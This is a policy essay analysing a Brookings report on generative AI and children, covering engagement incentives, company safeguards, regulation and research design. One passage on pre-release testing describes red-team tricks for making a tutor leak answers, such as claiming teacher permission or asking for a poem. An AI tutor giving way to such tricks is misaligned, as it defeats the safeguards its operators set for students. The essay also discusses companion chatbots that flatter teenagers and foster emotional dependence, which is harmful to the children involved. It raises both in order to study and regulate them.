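Recommendation 9 begins with how companies measure success. Social media companies earned $11 billion in 2022 from advertisements to children under 18, according to research that Burns and colleagues cite. A company paid for each advertisement earns about as much from an hour of cooking videos as from an hour of videos about self-harm. The authors think companies that make AI companions have the same incentive to keep children talking.

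The report also found pressure to keep engagement up in educational technology. The leader of one company said that adding AI to its product had nearly halved the time teachers needed to produce administrative reports, and that the board then complained that engagement had fallen. If an administrative report used to take 40 minutes and now takes a little over 20, the teacher saves almost 20 minutes, but a chart of minutes per user shows this as a decline.

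This single anecdote shows that the problem can exist in a company that sells to schools and has no advertising, but not how many boards think this way. Schools may encourage the problem, since districts often ask how much people used the software when deciding whether to renew a contract.

Burns and colleagues want investors and funders to measure a product's effect on its users, for instance through indicators of digital well-being. More time spent on a product isn't always a bad sign, though. Students in Tennessee gained more in the year they practised more, and students have to use a tutor to learn from it. A better measure for a learning tool would be what students can do without it after a given number of hours. For a teacher's administrative tool, it is better if the same report takes fewer minutes. Neither measure is hard to define, but testing students without the tool costs money,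 while the software counts minutes for free.

The incentive also makes the four designs harder to sell. If people dislike tools that make them think, a company that adopts cognitive forcing on its own may lose students to one that doesn't. This is the best argument for common standards, and Burns and colleagues recommend that governments require such standards. They point to the Children and AI Design Code from the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity. Among other things, the code would let a child complain about a product without logging in.

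### Testing, parental controls and advisory boards

Burns and colleagues also ask companies to test products before release. In user testing, ordinary users try the product under normal conditions. In red teaming, skilled testers attack it as a determined opponent would. User testing of a tutor that is supposed to withhold answers might show that children give up after the second hint. A red team might tell the tutor that the teacher has given permission to see the solution, or ask for the answer as a poem. Researchers have started to study such tricks, for example in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors Against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026).

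The brief also suggests checks such as enforcing breaks and monitoring for signs that a child is withdrawing from other people. Monitoring could catch something important, but the company would have to analyse a child's private conversations over weeks, and recommendation 11 is that schools should prefer products that collect as little data as possible. The brief doesn't resolve this conflict. As a compromise, companies could check every child's chats for signs of immediate danger, but look for slower changes only if the family had agreed.

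Parental controls are another suggested safety feature. Parents could link their account to their child's, limit time and content, and receive a notification if the child's behaviour suggested self-harm. OpenAI introduced similar controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. The notification is the most valuable part because the company monitors for problems and the parent has to act only when something seems wrong. The other controls give families more to do, and they don't work if a teenager declines the link or opens a second account.

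Burns and colleagues adopt the American Psychological Association's proposal for advisory boards that include scientists, young people, ethicists and health professionals. OpenAI set up a council of eight experts on well-being in October 2025, but kept responsibility for its own decisions. The council only partly meets the recommendation because its members were adult researchers and clinicians, with no young people. The recommendation doesn't specify what powers a board should have. A board would protect children better if it could see test results before a launch and publish its objections.

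### What companies had changed by late 2026

Study modes are the most direct response to "teach, not tell". OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google (2025) offers "step-by-step guidance" in Guided Learning. These modes meet recommendation 3 only while a student uses them. Guided Learning did well in Sierra Leone, where teachers ran the lessons, but a student working alone can switch to the ordinary chatbot.

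Google's plan to change Search could matter more, because students wouldn't have to choose a special mode. Gould (2026), in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*, reported that Google has promised that its AI Overviews summaries and conversational AI Mode will guide students through problems instead of giving "quick answers to schoolwork". Whether this counts as teaching depends on whether students work out the steps themselves, since a fully worked solution is also step-by-step but still gives them the answer.

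Age checks and limits on companions respond to recommendation 9. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users were under 18 so it could give them a more restricted version. Giving children a different product from adults requires an age check, but the check protects them only as well as that product does, and it will misjudge some users. Character.AI went further in late 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This is the clearest case of a company giving up children's time on its platform. If the company can tell who is under 18, the restriction fully meets the recommendation's aim for that product, though children can still go to another app.

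Edits by Google within three months moved both toward and away from what the report asks. In August 2026 the company opened Gemini in Classroom, its platform for assignments and course materials, to students of all ages. According to eNCA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026), the feature offered study guides, quizzes and help with specific assignments, and it was on by default wherever a school had already enabled Gemini. The link to assignments brings the feature fairly close to narrow use, but the default setting works against this because it gave students the tool before their teachers had planned anything with it.

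On 3 November, after criticism from parents, teachers and two US senators, Google announced a change that Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, called an "on/off" switch. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search will be off for school students until an administrator turns them on. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, wrote that the change would start in early 2027, but Google told AFP, the news agency that supplied eNCA's story, that it had not set a date.

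Administrators could already switch Gemini in Classroom on or off, as Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* explains, so for that product only the default is new. That is still an improvement, because more than 150 million students use Classroom, and those in districts where nobody has time to read the settings will now get no chatbot instead of getting one automatically.

Google first suggested that a school which refused AI would lose Search altogether, then clarified that schools can enable each service separately and so keep Search without Gemini. But *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026) points out that the plan includes no version of Search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, said that search and AI are "deeply integrated". The limit seems unlikely to be purely technical, because New York City had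 already disabled AI Mode on its students' Chromebooks, and Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, said that the rival search engine DuckDuckGo lets people opt out of AI.

The switch does little for recommendation 3 because it controls whether students get a tool, not how the tool teaches. It's also a poor example of recommendation 2. Mennuti (2026) wrote for Google in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* that the company develops its products with schools around the world, and Google attributes the new controls to feedback from educators. Yet the largest school system in the United States was asking Google for details after the announcement, and the plan doesn't provide the way to remove AI Overviews that the school system had requested. Google responded to complaints about a finished product, whereas teachers at NOLAI would have been involved when the August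 default was proposed.

An AI-free search wouldn't make students work out 15 + 27 themselves, because Google's built-in calculator has answered sums for years. It would make more difference for a question such as why the French Revolution began. Students would have to open a link, read the page and decide what matters, instead of having much of that done for them by a summary at the top of the results.

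## What the report asks of governments, funders and researchers

The Brookings report asks governments to regulate educational AI, so that children's safety depends less on what a company decides (recommendation 10). For example, Google promised to switch Gemini off by default for school students because people complained, but it could later reverse that decision. The report also asks for funding for AI where schools can't afford it (recommendation 8) and for research on how children learn and develop alongside AI (recommendation 4).

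### Six legal approaches to one chatbot

The March brief, Brookings' *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026), lists six legal approaches under recommendation 10 that could all be called "regulating AI". They would hold different people responsible for different things.

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that helps teenagers with homework and then chats with them as a friend. A fourteen-year-old girl opens it at seven for help with algebra and is still talking to it at midnight. After a few months she sleeps badly and has stopped seeing her friends.

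| Approach | What it would mean for this chatbot | Who would be liable, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination across government | one national body keeps the rules of different ministries consistent | nobody, until a ministry has a rule to enforce |
| Safety built into design | the law sets technical requirements, such as no companion in homework mode | the company, once it offers a version without them |
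| AI-specific law | the chatbot falls into a risk class with its own duties | mainly the company, if it neglects those duties |
| Independent audits tied to funding | an auditor tests it against minimum standards | a school district that buys it unaudited could lose money |
| Duty of care | the company must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm | the company, usually after a child comes to harm |
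| Data sovereignty | the girl's conversations stay on servers in her own country | the company, if it stores them abroad |

The duty of care fits the girl's case most closely, but her parents would find it hard to prove that the company could have foreseen the harm and that the chatbot caused it, since trouble at school might also explain why she withdrew. Design rules don't require that proof. A regulator can check whether the companion is off in homework mode before anyone gets hurt. But a company could follow every design rule and still build something that keeps teenagers up until midnight, so the two approaches work better together.

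For audits in the United States, Brookings suggests the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards. The government could pay districts extra for buying audited tools, or forbid them to spend federal money on unaudited ones. The brief also lists withholding funds from districts that have had problems with unaudited tools, which would take money from students already affected by those problems. None of this would help the girl if she had downloaded the chatbot herself. The brief also lists legal protection for companies whose tools comply. That could leave her worse off if the audit had checked only privacy and the company could use it as a defence.

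Data sovereignty addresses a different danger. India, Nigeria, Vietnam and South Africa have updated their laws to require more local storage and control of data, partly because foreign companies profit from that data. Local storage might keep the girl's secrets from a foreign court, but it wouldn't protect them from her own government or a thief, and it wouldn't make the chatbot flatter her any less. The brief draws some of its support for data sovereignty from Broadcom, which sells software for national clouds.

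### How the EU AI Act treats education

The brief's model for AI-specific law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI into four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and requires companies to show that high-risk systems meet its standards.

In education, the EU AI Act's high-risk class includes systems that decide admissions or evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Limante, 2026). That wording seems to cover a tutor that chooses the next exercise from a student's last answer, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the class as covering only evaluations that count towards a final grade or qualification. They exclude tutors that give feedback and most tools that students choose for themselves.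 The guidelines are a draft, and a court could still read the Act more broadly.

On the European Commission's reading, the homework chatbot isn't high-risk if it only helps with algebra, but it becomes high-risk if it sends the teacher graded reports at the end of each unit and the teacher uses them for final marks. The education rules don't cover the midnight conversations. The same logic explains why the Commission's help page, *Education and vocational training*, classifies software that watches for cheating during exams as high-risk, but not software that checks homework for plagiarism.

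This is a reasonable way to protect students from unfair grades and admissions. But the Brookings report's main concern is widespread use, and the education class doesn't cover most of it. Other parts of the Act may help, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. It would be difficult, though, to prove that an affectionate chatbot broke that ban.

General chatbots could come under the high-risk rules in another way. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the draft guidelines treat a system sold for almost any purpose as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable and its maker doesn't consistently exclude them. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude them. A general chatbot might therefore have to meet strict requirements because teachers can grade exams with it, regardless of whether teenagers use it as a companion.

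The EU has also delayed its high-risk rules for education, which should have applied from 2 August 2026. According to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament endorsed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force and that the new date is 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. A school that buys an AI grading system today will wait another year for the protection that Brookings recommends as a model.

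The January commentary from Brookings also says the Act enforces age limits for AI meant for adults. The March brief, citing UNESCO guidance, instead lists such limits as something governments should introduce. This is more accurate, because the Act sets no general minimum age for chatbots. The Commission also updated its guidelines on AI for teachers and school leaders in 2026, but these are non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

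### Duties of care and loyalty

The brief cites Vermont, North Carolina and Britain for laws that make companies responsible for children's well-being, but its description of each is not quite accurate.

The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025), or Act 63, became law in June 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits companies from using minors' data or designing products in ways that result in discrimination, or in emotional distress or compulsive use that was reasonably foreseeable. This looks stricter than the usual duty of care, because a company could take reasonable steps and still break the law if foreseeable compulsive use followed.

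The law applies to businesses that earn most of their revenue online, offer services minors are reasonably likely to use, and meet the other conditions listed in DRM's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*. Both the state's attorney general and individuals can sue, according to Reed Smith's *Another Age Appropriate Design Code bill passed in Vermont*. If the girl lived in Vermont, her parents could bring a case from January without waiting for the state to act.

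Under the Act, the parents couldn't use the content of the media that a minor views to establish distress or compulsive use. That exception makes sense for a video site, where it keeps the law from being used to censor upsetting videos. But a chatbot company could argue that everything its chatbot writes is content, including "Don't go yet, I'll miss you." The parents would do better to point to design features, such as late-night notifications or a character that remembers the girl's secrets. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish content from design features.

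North Carolina has not imposed a duty of loyalty that prevents chatbots from creating emotional dependence, although the brief says the state goes further by "imposing" one. Senate Bill 624 would impose the duty, but it went to a committee in March 2025, and LegiList's *SB 624* (2025) shows no later action. The sponsor, Jim Burgin, introduced another chatbot bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), which went to the same committee in May. Another senator moved to attach a duty of loyalty to a House bill through the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026). These attempts show that the idea has support.

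The bill still shows what a duty of loyalty would add to a duty of care. UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* explains that the bill would bar companies from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. Under a duty of care, the company must not hurt the girl, and a duty of loyalty would also stop it from putting its own interest first, for example by making the chatbot more affectionate whenever she tried to log off. The bill exempts services that are purely educational and make no money from advertising or other commercial uses. A charity's maths tutor would be exempt, but would lose the exemption if the charity added a companion. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) describes how the bill would also require a state licence for any chatbot that deals substantially with health information. A companion that teenagers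 consult about depression might need one.

The brief dates Britain's pioneering step to 2020 but supports this partly with a July 2022 government paper that proposed a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, an odd source for a strict new duty. The step was probably the Age Appropriate Design Code, which took effect in September 2020. Under it, online services should put children's best interests first and set privacy high by default. The code was influential, but it is a code under data protection law. Broader duties to protect children online came with the Online Safety Act of 2023. As passed, that Act mainly covered search engines and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that talks privately to one child could fall outside it.

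### American policy in late 2026

The federal government has done more to promote AI in schools than to regulate it. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, which set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and told the Education Department to prioritize AI in teacher-training grants. The order overlaps with Brookings's recommendations on AI literacy and training, but it gives companies no new safety duties. A 1998 federal law requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, so it doesn't cover most secondary school students.

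States have mostly started with guidance. Brookings counted 31 states with guidance or policies on AI in schools by December 2025, six more than in January. If states kept up that pace, about 37 would have them by the end of 2026. These documents often cover online safety, privacy and cheating. They are advice for schools, so a company whose chatbot a child uses at home can ignore them.

Laws aimed at the chatbots themselves are newer. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants more of these laws, tracks them in *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. The table combines several entries from that tracker with California's law and the Vermont act.

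| State | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243: break reminders for minors and a procedure for suicidal users of companions | in force since January 2026 |
| Nebraska | LB 525: protects minors from extreme harms | became law in 2026 |
| New York | A10008C: bans companions for minors on social media platforms | became law in 2026 |
| New York | SB 9408: moratorium on companion chatbots in toys | passed both houses in 2026 |
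| Vermont | Act 63: duty of care in design and use of data | takes effect January 2027 |
| North Carolina | SB 624: duty of loyalty | in committee |

Nebraska's legislature passed the bill on extreme harms, but a bill against manipulative features failed in the same year. It is much easier to agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide than to agree on how much flattery is too much. The girl in the example has suffered no extreme harm, so a law like Nebraska's might do little for her. New York's ban would apply only if she found her companion on a social media platform.

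A duty of care would also go further than ordinary laws against misleading the public. Under those laws, a state has to find something misleading in what a company told people, which is harder if the company promised nothing about safety. Such a company could still break a duty of care.

### The case for lighter regulation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks some states are going too far. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) criticises North Carolina's duty of loyalty as sweeping. ITIF prefers narrower rules, such as clear disclosure that a chatbot is an AI, limits on virtual rewards for staying online, and a requirement that licensed professionals help design mental health chatbots, which Utah adopted in 2025.

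The strongest point in favour of this view is that there is no agreed definition of emotional dependence on a chatbot. A company can't test for dependence in a lonely teenager as easily as it can test whether its chatbot discloses that it is an AI. If it faced lawsuits over a vague standard, it might bar all teenagers, including those who use the chatbot well. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason in October 2025 for vetoing a stricter California bill on children's chatbots, which he feared could amount to a total ban for minors. Such a ban would go further than the Brookings report, which calls for children to keep the benefits of narrow use.

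Raposo (2026) makes a related complaint about Europe in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the requirements. If so, a small company with a good grading tool will face the same burden in December 2027 that it would have faced in August 2026.

Campaigners want nearly the opposite. The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for state legislators from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, would require safe design for any feature reasonably likely to cause harms such as psychiatric injury, compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors. Disclosure alone seems weak, since the girl in the example presumably knows that her friend is a chatbot. But experiments on companion chatbots have been short and have mostly found little effect on loneliness. The evidence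 justifies firm liability now for severe and foreseeable harms. For dependence, rules about particular features, such as notifications at night, would be easier to follow and enforce than a general duty.

### Paying for access

Recommendation 8 deals with what Brookings calls the AI divide. Many governments can't afford the connections, devices and software that are standard in richer countries, and cuts to foreign aid have made this worse. The brief suggests ways to raise money from other sources, and its most concrete examples come from South Africa and Sierra Leone.

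South Africa uses the licences that telecommunications companies need to operate as a way to get schools online. Internet providers must give schools at least 50% off their normal prices for internet access, equipment and technical support, and the government can fine those that don't. A discount doesn't help a village school without a connection, so companies that buy rights to radio frequencies must also connect set numbers of schools. The latest group has to connect more than 18,500 between them. The education ministry doesn't have to pay for this, though the companies may pass the cost on to other customers. The brief describes these obligations but doesn't report how many schools the companies have connected.

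In Sierra Leone's Education Innovation Challenge, investors provide the initial money, organisations such as Rising Academies and Save the Children work with schools, and funders pay according to how much children learn. The programme has $18 million over three years for about 134,000 children in 325 primary schools, or roughly $45 per child a year. This is above the programme's cap of $36 per child, so the total presumably includes other costs such as evaluation. Independent evaluators found statistically significant gains in mathematics and English in the second year.

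This is a good example of payment by results, but it isn't evidence for AI. The technology in the brief is WhatsApp, text messages and phone calls, used to coach teachers. Payment by results would suit AI tutors well, because a company would earn nothing for hours on screen if children hadn't learned. The payments would have to depend on tests taken without AI, though, or a chatbot that gives answers would appear to work well. And if funders paid only for results in mathematics and English, a provider would have no financial reason to notice that children were becoming lonely.

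Another suggestion, the build-operate-transfer contract, fits AI badly. Under such a contract, a private company builds and runs something, then hands it to the state after a fixed period, typically 30 years. African policymakers in the study favoured the idea, but the brief says examples in educational technology are hard to find. A 30-year period is sensible for a cable or a building, but a school laptop would be unusable long before the handover.

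### Does wider access fit the verdict?

Recommendation 8 fits poorly with the report's conclusion that the risks of AI currently overshadow its benefits. If most children would be better off using less AI, it seems odd to raise money to give more children access to it. Writing for the National Education Policy Center (NEPC), Penuel complains that the report is reluctant to judge whether future benefits can outweigh current risks. That complaint is most serious here, because a ministry that builds a network is betting on those future benefits.

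The two are compatible if access means narrow use. Some of Brookings's proposals fit this description, such as small language models that run offline on school devices. South Africa's education department also hosts free digital content for the national curriculum, which students can reach for about two South African cents a day. A child with vetted lessons on an offline tablet gets several of the benefits without being able to talk to an AI companion all night.

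General internet access is harder to reconcile with the verdict. The report cites the study that linked the spread of 3G to lower test scores and a weaker sense of belonging. A school connection isn't the same as every student having a phone, but it still provides access to the whole internet, including general chatbots. The January commentary from Brookings warns that privileged students may use AI to extend their abilities while disadvantaged students use it to replace their thinking. If that's right, equal access could widen the gap in learning. The Sierra Leone trial of Gemini is consistent with this, since stronger students gained most even with a teacher in the room.

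AI may be worth paying for now where a child has no school or no qualified teacher, since it would displace little. Elsewhere, funders would do better to pay for trained teachers and vetted materials first, and to compare any AI project with what the same money would buy without AI. For example, a programme that coaches teachers by phone costs $36 a child and would be hard to beat.

### Research, and the comparison with medicines

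In Recommendation 4, Brookings asks for research on the risks and how to reduce them, on which children benefit and under what conditions, on teachers, and on schools with few resources. It wants some studies to produce quick answers and others to follow children for years, even after the projects that funded them end. It also calls for research on AI therapy for students who can't see a professional, so it doesn't consider every emotional conversation with a chatbot harmful.

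Brookings wants research on AI done quickly so that it can influence products and laws before change becomes expensive, as it did with social media. By the time good research on social media's effects on children was widely available, companies had built their businesses around keeping people online.

A member of the Delphi panel proposed that governments consider studying general chatbots and AI companions as they study medicines. Trials would weigh benefits against risks, labels would warn of proven harms, and continued monitoring could lead to limits for certain ages or conditions. Researchers wouldn't need to understand a chatbot fully before testing it, just as doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work.

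The comparison with drug trials is limited because a pill contains the same substance years after its trial, while a company may change a chatbot every month. By the end of a two-year trial, the tested version would no longer exist, as has already happened with the GPT-4 tutor in the Turkish experiment. Researchers could partly solve this by testing features that outlast any one model, such as withholding answers or remembering personal details, and by requiring a short new test after each major update.

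Exposure to AI is a harder problem, because most American teenagers have already used it and those who haven't are probably unusual. Drug researchers can easily find people who have never taken a new medicine, since it can't be sold until a regulator approves it. Even if researchers gave a chatbot to half of a group, the other half could use a different one at home, as students in the Maryland trial could. A more practical trial would assign students to different versions, for instance with and without a companion, or start with younger children who have used AI little. Students can also affect each other more than patients in a drug trial usually do, because a class full of AI-written homework can mislead the teacher about everyone. Trials would therefore often need to assign whole classes or schools, which requires many more children.

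Damage to a child's ability to think or make friends might take years to appear. Medical researchers studying slow diseases often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. This works only if the early measure predicts the later one. In the Turkish experiment, practice scores rose while exam scores fell, so a regulator who relied on practice scores would have approved the harmful version.

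Trials would also miss rare, severe harms. If a chatbot severely harmed one child in 10,000 each year, researchers who gave it to 1,000 children for a year would have about a 90% chance of seeing no cases. They would need about 30,000 children for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Drug trials have the same problem, so regulators collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. This part of the comparison with medicine fits chatbots best. Governments could require companies to report serious incidents involving minors, and could restrict a feature if the reports linked it to harm, without first taking every chatbot off the market.

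Brookings suggests using the Bradford Hill criteria to assess emotional harm, where a long experiment might be unethical. Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, set them out in 1965 for judging whether a link is causal. They include how strong the link is, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm. So far, the evidence that AI companions cause harm is weak by these criteria. The year-long study of Character.AI users found only a tiny link between use and lower well-being, and it couldn't show whether heavy use came before people spent less time with others. A better study would measure children's friendships before they first tried a companion and then record how much they used it. It would need to start soon, while enough children have still never used one.
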